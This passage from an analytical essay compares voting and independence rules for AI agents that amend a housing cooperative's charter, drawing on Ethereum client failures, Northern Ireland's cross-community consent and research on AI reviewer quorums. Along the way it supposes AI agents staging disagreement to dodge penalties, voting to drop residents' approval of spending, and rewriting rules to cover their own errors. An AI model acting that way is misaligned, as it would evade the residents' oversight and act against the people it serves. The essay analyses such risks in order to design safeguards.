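Even so, a two-thirds vote among all 27 programs would have been right on every test. The vote needs 18 correct programs, and there were always at least 19, since no more than eight ever failed on the same test. Each program failed so rarely that correlation ten times higher than expected never made the vote wrong. Correlation mattered far more in Kohli's panel of nine language models because each model was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions.

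Knight and Leveson tested one fairly small program, and most of their programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded that the method was less reliable than calculations that assume independence suggest, not that it was useless.

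A developer would also find it hard to prove that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where failures must be extremely rare. The cooperative would face a milder version of this problem. If a thousand test votes never produced a unanimous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as one in 300.

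Interest in the method has returned because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. But if one model writes every version, the versions may share that model's mistakes as well as errors caused by the difficulty of the problem.

### December 2025: Prysm fails and finality holds

On 4 December 2025 nearly all computers running Prysm on the main network became overloaded. They had received votes that referred to an old block, and a bug made Prysm repeat heavy calculations to check them. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* reports that 248 of 1,344 expected blocks were missing over about four and a half hours. The share of validators taking part fell to about 75% but stayed above two thirds, and blocks continued to become final.

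Roughly a fifth of the network ran Prysm. If that share had still been 68.1%, as it was in January 2022, the same failure would have stopped finality. Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, credits the variety of clients for the limited effect on users.

However, the contrast with Holesky is partly due to the kind of failure. Prysm's validators failed to vote, whereas those on Holesky voted for something invalid. Missing votes can only block a decision, not pass one. The Prysm incident shows that a minority's failure need not halt a two-thirds vote, but it did not test whether the other clients would have rejected an invalid block.

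Counting the validators on one client isn't enough, because separately written clients can fail together. In an earlier failure in May 2023, the main network lost finality twice, for 25 minutes and then for about an hour. Only a third of the network ran Prysm, but participation fell as low as 31% because old votes overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku.

Lighthouse kept working because it ignored those votes. Offchain Labs says that Prysm processed them so it could choose correctly if the network split, and that Lighthouse's shortcut could have made a real split worse. The clients protected the network because their developers had made different decisions about the same risk. This is a reason for the cooperative to look for agents that handle an ambiguous amendment differently, not just agents with different developers.

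Lighthouse has since become the dominant client. Lido, a staking service, put Lighthouse's share of the network at 50.95% in late 2025, up from about 46% a year earlier. Shortly after the December failure, Offchain Labs cited an estimate of more than 56% and attributed the increase partly to that failure. In June 2026 Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* listed Lighthouse on 54.7% of the computers running a consensus client. The failure of one client may therefore have led operators to switch to Lighthouse, the client whose own failure would do the most harm.

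These shares are uncertain. *Data Methodology* explains that nobody can tell for sure which client a validator runs, and that counting computers gives too much weight to the ones running few validators. Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* instead looked at the validators due to propose blocks, and found that about 45% used only Lighthouse in December 2025. But all these estimates are above one third, so if Lighthouse failed as Prysm did, the main network would probably lose finality.

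### Making voters pay for failing together

Ethereum tries to discourage this concentration with a penalty that grows when many validators commit a slashable offence around the same time. A validator that accidentally signs contradictory votes loses relatively little if it is the only one, but much more if a bug makes every validator on a popular client do the same. Operators therefore have a financial reason to choose a less common client.

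Suppose a simple version of such a penalty takes from each offender three times the fraction of all stake that offends, up to its whole deposit. A bug in a client with 10% of the stake would then cost each of its users 30% of their deposit, while a bug in a client with half the stake would cost each of its users their whole deposit. If the two clients are equally likely to fail, the expected loss is more than three times as high on the popular one. But if the popular client fails less than 30% as often as the other, its expected loss is lower. A similar trade-off may explain why Ethereum's penalties have not kept Lighthouse below half.

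Unlike a cap on each client, the penalty works even if nobody knows which client a validator runs. It depends on how many validators offend together, whatever the cause. In an electorate of language models, it would also cover pairs like the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues found, which a cap based on developers would miss.

If the cooperative copies Ethereum's penalty, it should charge the operator who chose the models. On Ethereum, the operator who picks the client also loses the money. The cooperative's agents can't choose their base model, so taking credits from them would not make them more varied. It could even encourage them to stage disagreement. Ten copies could arrange for three of them to vote no on every amendment, which would reduce the number at fault, but the amendments would still pass with seven votes.

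The cooperative would also need a fault it could prove. Slashing applies to contradictory votes, which anyone can verify from the signatures, but a vote to drop the residents' approval clause would not contradict another vote. The charter could instead require each agent to sign the factual claims behind its vote, such as that the clause has never prevented a loss. If an audit found a claim false, the operator would pay a charge that rose steeply with the number of agents that signed it.

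This would give the operator a reason to avoid shared errors, but not shared preferences. Penalising agreement itself would discourage both, but it would also penalise ten agents that correctly agreed to raise an outdated spending limit.

### Checking a rule and choosing one

Validators check whether blocks follow existing rules, whereas agents amending a charter choose the rules. On Holesky, developers could say that the supermajority was wrong because the network had one correct deposit address, so Erigon and Reth were right however little stake supported them. No specification could similarly show that ten agents were wrong to want the approval clause removed. The Ethereum cases therefore provide strong evidence about shared error but little about shared preference.

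Ethereum changes its rules through a process separate from the validators' two-thirds vote. Developers agree on upgrades in regular calls and publish new versions of the clients, which operators then have to install. The agents in the cooperative have more power, because they can rewrite the charter with the same seven votes they need to apply it.

A bug in an Ethereum client could still become part of the protocol. According to eth2book.info, if a client with two thirds of the stake finalised an invalid block, the community could change the specification and the other clients to reproduce the bug. This might be the quickest way to reunite the network, but it would be unfair to the validators that had followed the rules. The cooperative could face the same temptation if its agents misread the word "approval" and spent residents' money on that basis for a year. Amending the charter to match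 their reading would be easier than recovering the money, and the agents that had made the mistake would vote on the amendment.

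## Northern Ireland: separate consent from each community

Under an ordinary supermajority rule, a large enough bloc can change the constitution on its own, as Fidesz did in Hungary. A separate-consent rule prevents this by requiring approval within each defined group as well as overall. Northern Ireland has used such a rule since the Belfast Agreement of 1998, which largely ended thirty years of violent conflict over whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom, as unionists want, or join the Republic of Ireland, as nationalists want.

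Each member of the Northern Ireland Assembly registers as a unionist, a nationalist or "other", a choice known as a designation. Some decisions need cross-community support, and the Northern Ireland Act 1998 defines two ways to get it:

| Test | All members voting | Nationalists voting | Unionists voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel consent | More than 50% | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| Weighted majority | At least 60% | At least 40% | At least 40% |

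For most such decisions, meeting either test is enough. A proposal can therefore pass even if most unionists or most nationalists oppose it, as long as at least 40% of each group and 60% of voters overall support it.

### A 70% majority that failed

In 2001 the Assembly could elect a First Minister and deputy First Minister only by parallel consent. Northern Ireland had been without an elected First Minister since July, during a dispute over the disarmament of the IRA, a republican paramilitary group. The IRA began to give up its weapons in October. David Trimble, leader of the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP), then stood for election together with Mark Durkan of the SDLP, a nationalist party. The official report of the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001) gives the result of the vote on 2 November:

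| Designation | In favour | Voting | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | 38 | 38 | 100% |
| Unionist | 29 | 59 | 49.2% |
| Other | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| All members | 72 | 102 | 70.6% |

The motion failed because 30 of the 59 unionists opposed it. It would have passed if one of those 30 had voted yes, or if a weighted majority had been enough.

A two-thirds rule would also have elected the pair. Steven Agnew, then leader of the Green Party, wanted such a rule to replace designations, according to The Detail's *Petition of concern*. With 102 members voting, it would have required 68 votes, so any 35 members could have blocked a proposal. The 38 nationalists could have done so alone, but a bare majority of the unionists could not. A community with fewer than 35 members would have needed help from others. Separate consent gives a majority of each community a veto, however small the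 community is.

### How four members became unionists

One of the 29 unionists who voted for Trimble had been registered as a unionist for only about an hour. Jane Morrice and Monica McWilliams, the two members of the cross-community Women's Coalition, had both been registered as "other". Under the Assembly's standing orders, a change of designation took effect only after 30 days and lasted until the next election. On the morning of the vote, the Women's Coalition proposed letting changes take effect immediately.

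A weighted majority was enough for this amendment. The Northern Ireland Assembly recorded that all 37 nationalists who voted supported it, but only 26 of the 56 unionists (46.4%) did. The Speaker then opened two letters, in which Morrice changed her designation to unionist and McWilliams changed hers to nationalist. Morrice's change still left Trimble one vote short, and McWilliams's made no difference because every nationalist was already in favour.

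So electing a First Minister required a majority of unionists, but only 40% of them had to support a change to who counted as a unionist. Hungary's four-fifths clause had the same weakness, because a two-thirds vote could delete it.

Attention turned to the Alliance Party, whose five members were also registered as "other". Its leader, David Ford, said in the Northern Ireland Assembly on 2 November that its members would not "dress up for Hallowe'en". According to Cadwallader, the party gave way late the next night in return for a promised review of the voting procedures.

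On 6 November the Assembly changed the rule on designations again, and Ford and two colleagues became unionists. Members then voted a second time on Trimble and Durkan. The Northern Ireland Assembly lists the same 70 members in favour and the same 29 against in both votes that morning:

| | Changing the designation rule | Electing Trimble and Durkan |
|---|---|---|
| All members in favour | 70 of 99 (70.7%) | 70 of 99 (70.7%) |
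| Nationalists in favour | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Unionists in favour | 28 of 57 (49.1%) | 31 of 60 (51.7%) |
| "Others" in favour | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Test that the vote met | Weighted majority | Parallel consent |

Trimble became First Minister although no unionist had changed their mind. One new unionist would have tied the vote at 29 to 29, so he needed at least two.

Douglas Hogg, a British MP, welcomed the election but complained of "sleight of hand" (Hansard, 2001). Supporters could reply that more than 70% of the Assembly wanted the result. Alban Maginness of the SDLP argued that the members least committed to the Belfast Agreement should not decide its fate, and that the real safeguard was the requirement of cross-community support for changing the rules. But that safeguard was the weighted majority, which let the Assembly remove a veto that most of the existing unionist members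 were using.

Peter Weir, an Ulster Unionist who voted against Trimble, warned that 28 unionists could register as nationalists for a day and supply the 40% nationalist support that a weighted majority needs. They would be enough even if up to 42 other nationalists voted no, because 28 is 40% of 70.

Peter Robinson of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) proposed that a member could change designation only if most members of the new group approved. This would have stopped the Alliance members, since 29 of the 57 unionists opposed the manoeuvre. It would also have let the majority in each community keep out people who might disagree with it. The Assembly rejected the proposal by 70 votes to 29.

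### Why "other" votes count for less

Morrice defended her change of designation by saying that her vote would otherwise have no value. The figures largely support her. If all five "others" had voted against Trimble on 2 November, he would still have had 67 of the 102 votes. Their support also could not make up for one missing unionist vote.

Under parallel consent, "others" can decide a vote only when the overall result is very close. With that day's attendance, the smallest possible majorities in the two communities were 30 unionists and 20 nationalists. Those 50 votes would have been two short of an overall majority, so the "others" could have decided the result. If two more unionists or nationalists had voted yes, the votes of the "others" would not have mattered.

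The system therefore breaks Goodin and List's condition of anonymity, because a vote's effect depends on who casts it. It may also give voters a reason to prefer candidates from the two main communities. Ford and Weir, who disagreed about almost everything else, both warned that designations entrench sectarian division.

### How the petition of concern became a veto

The Assembly decides most business by simple majority, but 30 members can sign a petition of concern to require cross-community support instead. The negotiators of the Belfast Agreement meant this to protect each community on important matters. A party that supplies more than 60% of a community's votes can use a petition to defeat almost anything. Between 2011 and 2016 the DUP held 38 seats, which was about two thirds of the unionist seats and enough to sign a petition alone.

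Members lodged 115 petitions in those five years, 86 of them from unionist parties, according to figures the political scientist Jon Tonge gave to a parliamentary committee (Hansard, *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting)*, 2021). He said that the DUP had clearly used the petition as a veto, most often on welfare reform. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* reports that the DUP opposed 47 amendments to one welfare bill, and that Sinn Féin, the SDLP and Agnew then used petitions to block changes at the bill's final stages. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Additional info on petitions of concern*, a research paper with figures to April 2013, found that almost half of the petitions against legislation related to the Caravans Bill and the Justice Bill.

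The parties agreed on reforms in 2020, and the UK Parliament enacted them in the *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022*. Thirty members must now sign a petition and thirty must confirm it after 14 days. The signatories can't all come from one party. They also can't use a petition to protect a member from a sanction for misconduct, or to block a bill at the vote on its general principles.

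Petitions had stopped before the law changed. *Petition of Concern Mechanism* (Lewis, 2022), a statement by the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, reports none between January 2020 and January 2022. This is probably partly because the DUP had fallen below 30 seats at the 2017 election.

In June 2026 the DUP used a petition to block an amendment that would have raised the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14. The petition reached 30 signatures when four UUP members signed it, according to Head Topics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*. The UUP's leader, Jon Burrows, said the amendment was flawed and belonged in a separate bill. The DUP had too few seats to fill a petition alone, and the 2022 reform would have prevented it from doing so anyway, but it could still find the missing signatures within its own community. Emerson (2026),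 in *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority*, attributes the block to three unionist parties.

Requiring signatures from two parties does not ensure that a petition concerns a community's vital interests. The human-rights group CAJ (2023) suggested that the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission should judge whether each petition is valid. This would restrict the veto to certain subjects, but people would then dispute what counts as a valid concern and who sits on the commission.

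Repeated petitions can also cause long delays. In 2001 opponents of Trimble lodged a new petition to delay his election by another day, and the Speaker refused it because they could have done the same every day. With a 14-day wait, the same tactic could delay a bill for months. The Assembly was slow to write the detailed rules for the reform, which were still missing in January 2026, as the SDLP's *O'Toole* (2026) complained. Later that year a committee proposed rules against chains of petitions, but these rules also need cross-community support, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*.

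### Did the rule keep both communities inside?

Robinson's party opposed the Belfast Agreement, but he made a good case for separate consent in 2001. Unionists had been content with Northern Ireland's old parliament, but nationalists had not, and it fell. Unionists later brought down a power-sharing government that nationalists would have kept. If institutions need the support of both communities to survive, a majority drawn mostly from one is not enough, however large.

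In October 2026, the three main unionist parties backed motions to exclude First Minister Michelle O'Neill and three other Sinn Féin ministers from office for a year, accusing them of joining an unlawful protest against a Protestant parade. The Irish Times' *Three unionist parties back motion of no confidence in Michelle O'Neill* (2026) notes that such motions need a majority of both unionists and nationalists. Most nationalist members belong to Sinn Féin, so unionists can't remove its ministers without Sinn Féin votes, even if a minister has broken the law.

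Still, no voting rule can make a party stay in government. Jonathan Buckley of the DUP said in March 2026 that a party can "walk away" whatever the rules are (Slugger O'Toole, *SDLP Motion on 'Equalising' First Minister titles*, 2026). In *Three modest reforms to make Stormont work again* (2026), SDLP leader Hanna lists "periodic collapse" among the familiar features of government in Northern Ireland. She wants the Speaker to be elected by a two-thirds majority, so that the Assembly can keep working when the parties fail to form a government. *Reform of a constitutional fundamental* argues against weakening the consent principle, and criticises the UK government for changing its procedures without cross-community support from the main parties.

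Separate consent has given each community a reason to take part, because the other can't outvote it on the matters it cares about most. It is hard to say how much the voting rule has helped keep both communities in the same institutions, since the Belfast Agreement changed so much else at the same time.

### Groups defined by territory

The Council of the European Union also counts its votes in two ways. Most laws need the support of 55% of member states, which is 15 of 27, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. The population requirement stops many small countries from outvoting a few large ones. The three largest countries have more than 35% of the population and could block any of these laws together if the rules didn't require at least four states for a block on population grounds.

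An amendment to the United States Constitution needs ratification by three quarters of the states, or 38 of 50. Any 13 states can therefore block one, even if they contain only a small share of the country's people. This rule doesn't give each state a veto, as Northern Ireland's does for its two main communities. But a state can't move its vote to another group, as members of the Northern Ireland Assembly have done by writing to the Speaker.

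Even so, officials can remove a territorial group's veto without persuading its holders, by redefining which groups count. Ethiopia's constitution requires approval by "all State Councils" for some amendments. allAfrica's *Govt Approves Constitutional Amendment* reports that in December 2026 one house of Ethiopia's parliament interpreted this as all councils currently operating, which excluded the region of Tigray. Parliament then approved an amendment without Tigray's consent.

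### What separate consent needs

Separate consent protects a provision only while enough members of at least one group want to keep it. In 2001 the nationalists voted together, but their 38 votes could not make up for a missing unionist vote. If both communities had wanted the same outcome, requiring consent from each would have added no protection. Likewise, dividing the housing cooperative's agents by developer would help protect the residents' approval clause only if the groups disagreed about it.

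The rule also requires that outsiders can check who belongs to each group. Nobody could prove that Ford was not a unionist, but an operator can record which base model each agent runs on. However, the operator could change the result by reassigning agents. Suppose a group of seven agents wants to drop the clause, a group of three wants to keep it, and an amendment needs a majority in each group. Moving four of the seven into the smaller group would give them four of its seven votes, which is enough to remove the clause.

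A veto needs limits too, and the petition of concern suggests that requiring a minimum number of signatures is a poor one, because allies can supply them. The cooperative could instead list the clauses that require separate consent. The three agents could then protect the residents' approval clause without being able to hold up the cleaning budget. Changing the list would also have to require separate consent, or the other seven agents could remove the clause from it.

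## Approval rules that count shared causes instead of voters

Separate consent sorts voters into groups and protects a clause only if the groups disagree. Another approach starts from causes that could sway many voters at once, such as a shared base model or data source. Jun He and Deying Yu of OpenKedge.io developed such rules in 2026 for groups of AI reviewers that approve changes to computer infrastructure, such as deleting a database or widening an account's permissions. A change takes effect once enough reviewers sign their approval, much as an amendment to the housing cooperative's charter takes effect with seven votes.

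### When every reviewer follows the rules

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) describe a proposal to give write access to an account that can only read a live system. Several AI reviewers receive the same request and the same evidence. Each one proves its identity, answers on time and signs a single vote. Enough of them approve the change for it to pass, and it breaches a security boundary. The decision still meets the voting system's standards for success, because no reviewer cheated and no messages were lost.

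Classical fault tolerance, the theory behind Ethereum's two-thirds rule, does not cover this failure. It covers a limited number of members that may crash, lie or collude. A group of 3f + 1 members can tolerate f faulty ones if it requires 2f + 1 votes, so a group of ten can tolerate three with a threshold of seven, the same as the cooperative's. But the theory assumes that every other member checks proposals correctly. If all ten agents honestly misread the accounts, all ten votes are wrong even though none of the agents counts as faulty.

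A rule that only counts votes can't reliably prevent bad decisions. The same reviewers could cast the same votes on the same evidence whether a change is safe or dangerous, and the rule would have to give the same result in both cases. According to He and Yu, preventing bad decisions also requires a reliable check of the proposal itself, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest members can be wrong together.

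### Thresholds with an allowance for honest mistakes

He and Yu develop the last of these options. Suppose a group of N members requires q approvals, and up to f members are dishonest. Let e be the largest number of honest members that might mistakenly approve the same bad proposal, and u the largest number that might fail to support a good one because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. The threshold then has to meet three conditions:

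| Purpose | Condition | Ten agents, seven votes, one dishonest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals can't pass | q > f + e | Holds if at most five honest agents are mistaken |
| Two conflicting decisions can't both pass | 2q − N > f | Holds, because 4 > 1 |
| Good proposals can pass | q ≤ N − f − u | Holds if at most two honest agents withhold support |

Two conflicting decisions can't both pass because any two groups of seven agents out of ten share at least four members. At most one of those four can be dishonest, and an honest agent would not sign both decisions. Honest mistakes don't weaken this protection, since a mistaken agent still signs only one of them.

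The other two conditions conflict, because a higher threshold tolerates more mistaken approvals but fewer members failing to support a good proposal. If all ten of the cooperative's agents run on one model and could all approve the same bad amendment, e is ten, and the threshold would have to be higher than the ten votes available.

He and Yu illustrate the problem with invented figures for seven reviewers, one of them dishonest. If all seven are copies of one model, five honest reviewers might approve a bad change and two might fail to support a good one. The threshold would have to be seven votes to stop bad changes, but a good change might get only four, so no threshold works. If the reviewers come from three model families, those numbers of mistaken honest reviewers fall to two and one, and a threshold of five meets all three conditions.

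A real group would have to measure e by testing its members on proposals known to be bad. The number of mistaken approvals must rarely exceed e, say on no more than 5% of bad proposals, so an average error rate isn't enough to determine e. Pairwise correlations don't determine it either, as He and Yu point out. In Kohli's panel, all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. If all nine also wrongly approved 5.1% of bad amendments, e would have to be nine to meet the 5% standard, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough to pass an amendment.

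Testing a few hundred examples can't show that failures are as rare as one in a million, and results from routine proposals may not hold for proposals designed to exploit a known weakness. The cooperative would face this second risk whenever an amendment's author knew how the agents' base model tends to respond.

### The smallest number of causes that can pass a decision

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) offers a measure, called the cut, that doesn't depend on error rates. An analyst lists every cause that could mislead the reviewers, such as a data source, a document or a software tool, and notes which reviewers each cause reaches. The list also includes one private cause per reviewer, for mistakes that nobody else shares. The cut is the smallest number of causes that together reach enough reviewers to pass a decision.

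Suppose a change needs three approvals from five reviewers, and three of the reviewers rely on the same stale data source. That source alone can lead to three mistaken approvals, so the cut is one. If only two reviewers relied on it, passing a bad change would also take a mistake by one of the others, and the cut would be two. If the reviewers shared no causes of error, the cut would be three. The cut can never be higher than the approval threshold, because individual mistakes by that many reviewers are always enough to pass a bad change.

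A group of any size can have a cut of one. If a single cause reaches every member, such as a document they all read, then it reaches enough members to pass a decision, so the cut is at most one. The cut can't be zero, because a decision needs at least one vote.

Adding voters without changing the threshold never raises the cut. Suppose two causes together reach seven of the cooperative's ten agents. If the cooperative adds 20 agents and still requires seven votes, those two causes still reach enough agents to pass an amendment. The cut therefore can't rise above two, and it falls to one if enough of the new agents depend on one of those causes.

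The proof applies to rules that require a fixed number of votes, not a fixed percentage. Under a 70% rule, increasing the number of agents from 10 to 100 would raise the threshold from 7 votes to 70. That could raise the cut, but only if the new agents added new causes, since 100 copies of one model would still have a cut of one.

### The cut for a charter amendment

He and Yu treat a flaw shared by all copies of a model as one possible common cause. Counting base models and private mistakes as the only causes, except in the last row, gives these cuts for the cooperative:

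| Ten agents | Cut at seven votes | Cut at ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| All on one model | 1 | 1 |
| Nine on one model, one on another | 1 | 2 |
| Five on each of two models | 2 | 2 |
| Three, three, two and two on four models | 3 | 4 |
| Each on a different model | 7 | 10 |
| Each on a different model, all reading one summary of the accounts | 1 | 1 |

The agents in the fourth row are divided among models as in the mixed world in Emergence World. No two models together have more than six agents, so a seven-vote rule has a cut of three. More generally, a seven-vote rule has a cut of at least three if no cause reaches more than three agents.

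These numbers depend on which shared causes have been identified. He and Yu describe two reviewers who use different data services and must both approve a change. The cut appears to be two, but it falls to one once someone finds that both services query the same database. Finding another shared cause can lower the cut but never raise it. The models from Google and Writer that gave almost identical wrong answers would count as two causes until someone discovered what linked them.

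The cut also measures how many agents a cause reaches, but not how likely it is to mislead them. Ten agents that read the same summary have a cut of one, even if the summary is nearly always right and some of them would notice an error. A low cut therefore means that a single failure could be enough to pass a bad amendment, but it doesn't measure how often that will happen.

### Different models reading one corrupted source

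The last row of the table matters to an operator who has paid for ten different models. One faulty summary could cause errors in all ten, much as a gap in one specification caused errors in three separately written programs on Holesky.

He and Yu simulated groups of three reviewers that had one corrupted source among their evidence. The table gives the share of unsafe changes they approved:

| Three simulated reviewers | Two approvals required | Three approvals required |
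|---|---|---|
| One model, one source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, one source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, three sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, three sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |

When two approvals were required, separate sources also raised the share of cases in which reviewers disagreed from 26% to about 91%. An operator could treat this disagreement as a sign that a source has failed.

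But the simulation could not have found a benefit from mixing models, because each reviewer that saw the corrupted source made a mistake with a preset probability, regardless of its model label. The comparison also excluded flaws shared by a whole model family. With those flaws included, the single model with three sources would have had a cut of one. The results follow from these assumptions and don't show that separate sources matter more than separate models.

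He and Yu specified 120 tasks for testing real models. In one, a monitoring service reports that a database copy is idle, although three queries are running on it and the activity appears in network logs and the database's own status report. The paper gives no results from real models, so it is unknown how often they would approve deleting the copy.

He and Yu propose software that would apply the cut after each successful vote. It would reconstruct which sources and tools each reviewer had used, treat unknown dependencies as shared, and block the change if the cut was too low. The group could then replace some reviewers, find separate evidence or change the threshold, but it would have to vote again. The cooperative could require a cut of three for any amendment to the approval clause. That would rule out an electorate whose agents all run on one model, if the operator kept honest records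 and the agents could not edit the list of causes.

### An approval rule tested on real models

An earlier design by the same researchers does have results from language models. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, built a prototype that chooses reviewers by a fixed procedure, so nobody can pick a panel that favors approval. It caps the correlation between any two reviewers' errors and limits how many reviewers can share a model family or a role. Approvals from reviewers with a good record and high confidence count for more, and reviewers in critical roles can veto a change. The requirements become stricter as the potential damage grows.

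He and Yu tested the prototype on invented changes to databases, access permissions and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed written rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several reviewers on one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full approval rule | 0.3% | 3.1% |
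| The full rule without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| The full rule with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The group that ran on one model did no better than a single agent checking its own work. But that model was small and fast, while the full rule could also use two leading models. Some of the full rule's advantage may come from better reviewers rather than more varied ones.

Roles made a much bigger difference here than in Emergence World, where ten different job titles did little to divide the Claude agents. Having a specific danger to look for may have helped the infrastructure reviewers. A reviewer responsible for backups, for example, would have reason to check whether a deletion removed the only usable copy. The cooperative could give one agent the sole task of finding amendments that weaken the residents' protection, and let it veto them.

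The 0.3% figure is about two approvals in 600 trials, with each of 120 unsafe scenarios run five times. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates, checked the labels themselves and did not name the models. Because He and Yu work at the company whose framework the prototype extends, independent replication would be valuable.

They also estimated that the full rule would approve 0.8% of unsafe changes if the correlation between reviewers' errors rose to 0.5, and 8.4% if the errors were fully correlated. The 0.8% estimate may be too low, because it relies on the same kind of bell-curve assumption that, in Chen's tests, underestimated how often large groups of models fail together.

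### One independent reviewer under a unanimity rule

A unanimity rule can work even if all but one of the reviewers fail together. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, simulated five reviewers of software changes. Honest reviewers judged correctly 70% of the time, and compromised ones approved everything. Under unanimity, the group approved fewer than 1% of bad changes with up to two compromised reviewers, 2.2% with three, 14.8% with four and all of them with five. Under majority rule, it approved 2.2% with only two compromised reviewers.

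The unanimity figures come from multiplying the rates at which honest reviewers approved bad changes. One honest reviewer approved 14.8% of them, apparently because only about half of its mistakes were approvals. Two honest reviewers, erring independently, both approved 2.2% of them (0.148 × 0.148).

Suppose nine of the cooperative's agents run on a model that always approves a damaging amendment, and the tenth runs on an unrelated model. If seven votes are enough, the amendment always passes. If amendments need all ten votes and the tenth agent is as reliable as the honest reviewer in the simulation, it passes 14.8% of the time. This large improvement requires only one different agent, but that agent's judgment must be independent of the other nine.

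Unanimity also blocks good changes. In another simulation, with three reviewers who were right only half the time, unanimity let through 1.6% of bad changes but refused 87.6% of good ones. Majority rule let through 6.1% of bad changes and refused 64.9% of good ones. A single reviewer that always objected stopped all work under any voting rule, because the system treats any serious objection as final.

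Prifti and colleagues accept this drawback because a blocked change is visible and a person can deal with it, whereas a wrongly approved one may go unnoticed. The cooperative would also need a person to judge whether a lone refusal was a malfunction or the only sound vote. The simulations also give little evidence of how independent real reviewers would be, and the researchers used only one reviewer when they tested their system on real software problems.

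### Preferences don't need a coincidence

He and Yu prove that a bad decision requires at least as many failures as the cut. This holds only if approving a bad proposal is a mistake and each mistake comes from a listed cause. In infrastructure, there is often a way to test whether a proposal is bad, such as checking whether a database still has active queries, but the cooperative has no such test for what its agents should want.

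The residents could declare invalid any amendment that lets the agents spend without asking. A vote for such an amendment would then be wrong, whatever the agent preferred. But if the residents can state this test clearly and enforce it, ordinary software could reject the amendment, and the clause requiring the agents to ask would no longer depend on how many of them voted to keep it.

Without such a test, a high cut gives much less protection against shared preferences than against shared errors. If three causes each fail independently on 5% of proposals, all three fail together on about one proposal in 8,000. But a preference can be present at every vote, so agents that share one could remove the clause on the first attempt, even with a cut of seven.

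A low cut is still informative, because a preference trained into one base model is passed on to all its copies, just as an error is. The residents could infer from a cut of seven that no single model controls the vote, but not how the models will vote.

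## Independence requirements for an AI electorate, compared on one example

A charter that aims for more independent causes still needs a rule for counting votes. Suppose several housing cooperatives form a federation, and 100 agents vote on its charter, which includes the residents' approval clause. Three developers supply the agents:

| Developer | Model | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70 |
| 1 | B | 15 |
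| 2 | C | 10 |
| 3 | D | 5 |

Developer 3 made D by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In this case the teacher was A.

We assume that all agents on the same model vote together. This is plausible here because dropping the approval clause, unlike the expulsion laws in Rehm's fishery, would not single out any agent.

### Raising the threshold

Under a two-thirds rule, an amendment needs 67 votes, and A has 70. The other 30 agents cannot pass or block an amendment.

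At a threshold of 90 votes, an amendment needs B's votes, because the other three models have only 85 between them. But developer 1 makes both A and B, and its 85 agents plus the five on D total exactly 90, so an amendment can pass without developer 2. At a threshold of 91, an amendment would need C's votes, and D's would no longer matter. The charter's drafters would need to know who will be voting to choose sensibly between 90 and 91, and the mix of models will change.

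Under unanimity, any agent can block an amendment, even if that agent is malfunctioning. This protects the approval clause from A, but it also lets A veto every improvement the residents might want.

### Capping developers and lineages

Suppose instead that each developer can cast at most 25 votes, all for the side that most of its agents support. Developer 1 then has 25 votes, developer 2 has ten and developer 3 has five. A two-thirds majority of these 40 votes requires 27, so developer 1 needs the support of one other developer. D's five votes are enough, and D is the model most likely to agree with A.

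The obvious repair, capping the votes of each lineage (all the models with a common ancestry), makes the bloc stronger in this example. Because D descends from A, it counts in the same lineage as A and B. Together they have 25 votes, and C has ten. A two-thirds majority of 35 is 24 votes, so the lineage can now pass amendments alone.

This happens because a bloc reaches two thirds when it has at least twice as many votes as everyone else combined. Developer 1 had 25 votes against 15, but the lineage has 25 against only 10. Developer 1 could also reach two thirds under the developer cap by moving B to a subsidiary that counted as a separate developer. A would then have 25 votes and B 15, against 15 for the others.

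Splitting each developer's capped votes in proportion would help a little, but only if B disagrees with A. A would control 20.6 of developer 1's 25 votes and B the other 4.4. A and D would then have 25.6 votes, just short of the 26.7 needed for two thirds, so B could refuse to vote with them.

The federation could also set the cap relative to the other voters, so that no lineage has more votes than all the others combined. The lineage of A, B and D would then have ten votes against C's ten, and neither side could pass anything without the other. If those three models always vote together, the electorate consists of two blocs however the votes are counted. Any rule must then let the larger bloc decide alone, let the ten agents on C decide alone, or give C a veto.

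### Requiring consent from each developer's agents

Separate consent gives C that veto openly. Under this rule, an amendment needs two thirds of all votes and a majority within each developer's group. A alone supplies both the two thirds and developer 1's majority, so B's 15 agents lose all influence. Five of the ten agents on C can block the amendment, and so can three of the five on D.

Three agents out of 100 can therefore stop any amendment. If D inherited A's preferences, this veto does little for the residents, but it can still block other changes. Grouping the agents by lineage would remove D's veto and keep C's, so the result depends on who defines the groups, as it did in Northern Ireland.

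### Discounting votes that move together

The federation could avoid drawing groups by giving less weight to models that tend to vote alike. One formula sets a model's weight at 1 divided by the sum of its correlations with every model in the electorate, including its correlation of 1 with itself. If three models always voted alike and a fourth had no correlation with them, each of the three would have a weight of 1/3 and the fourth would have a weight of 1.

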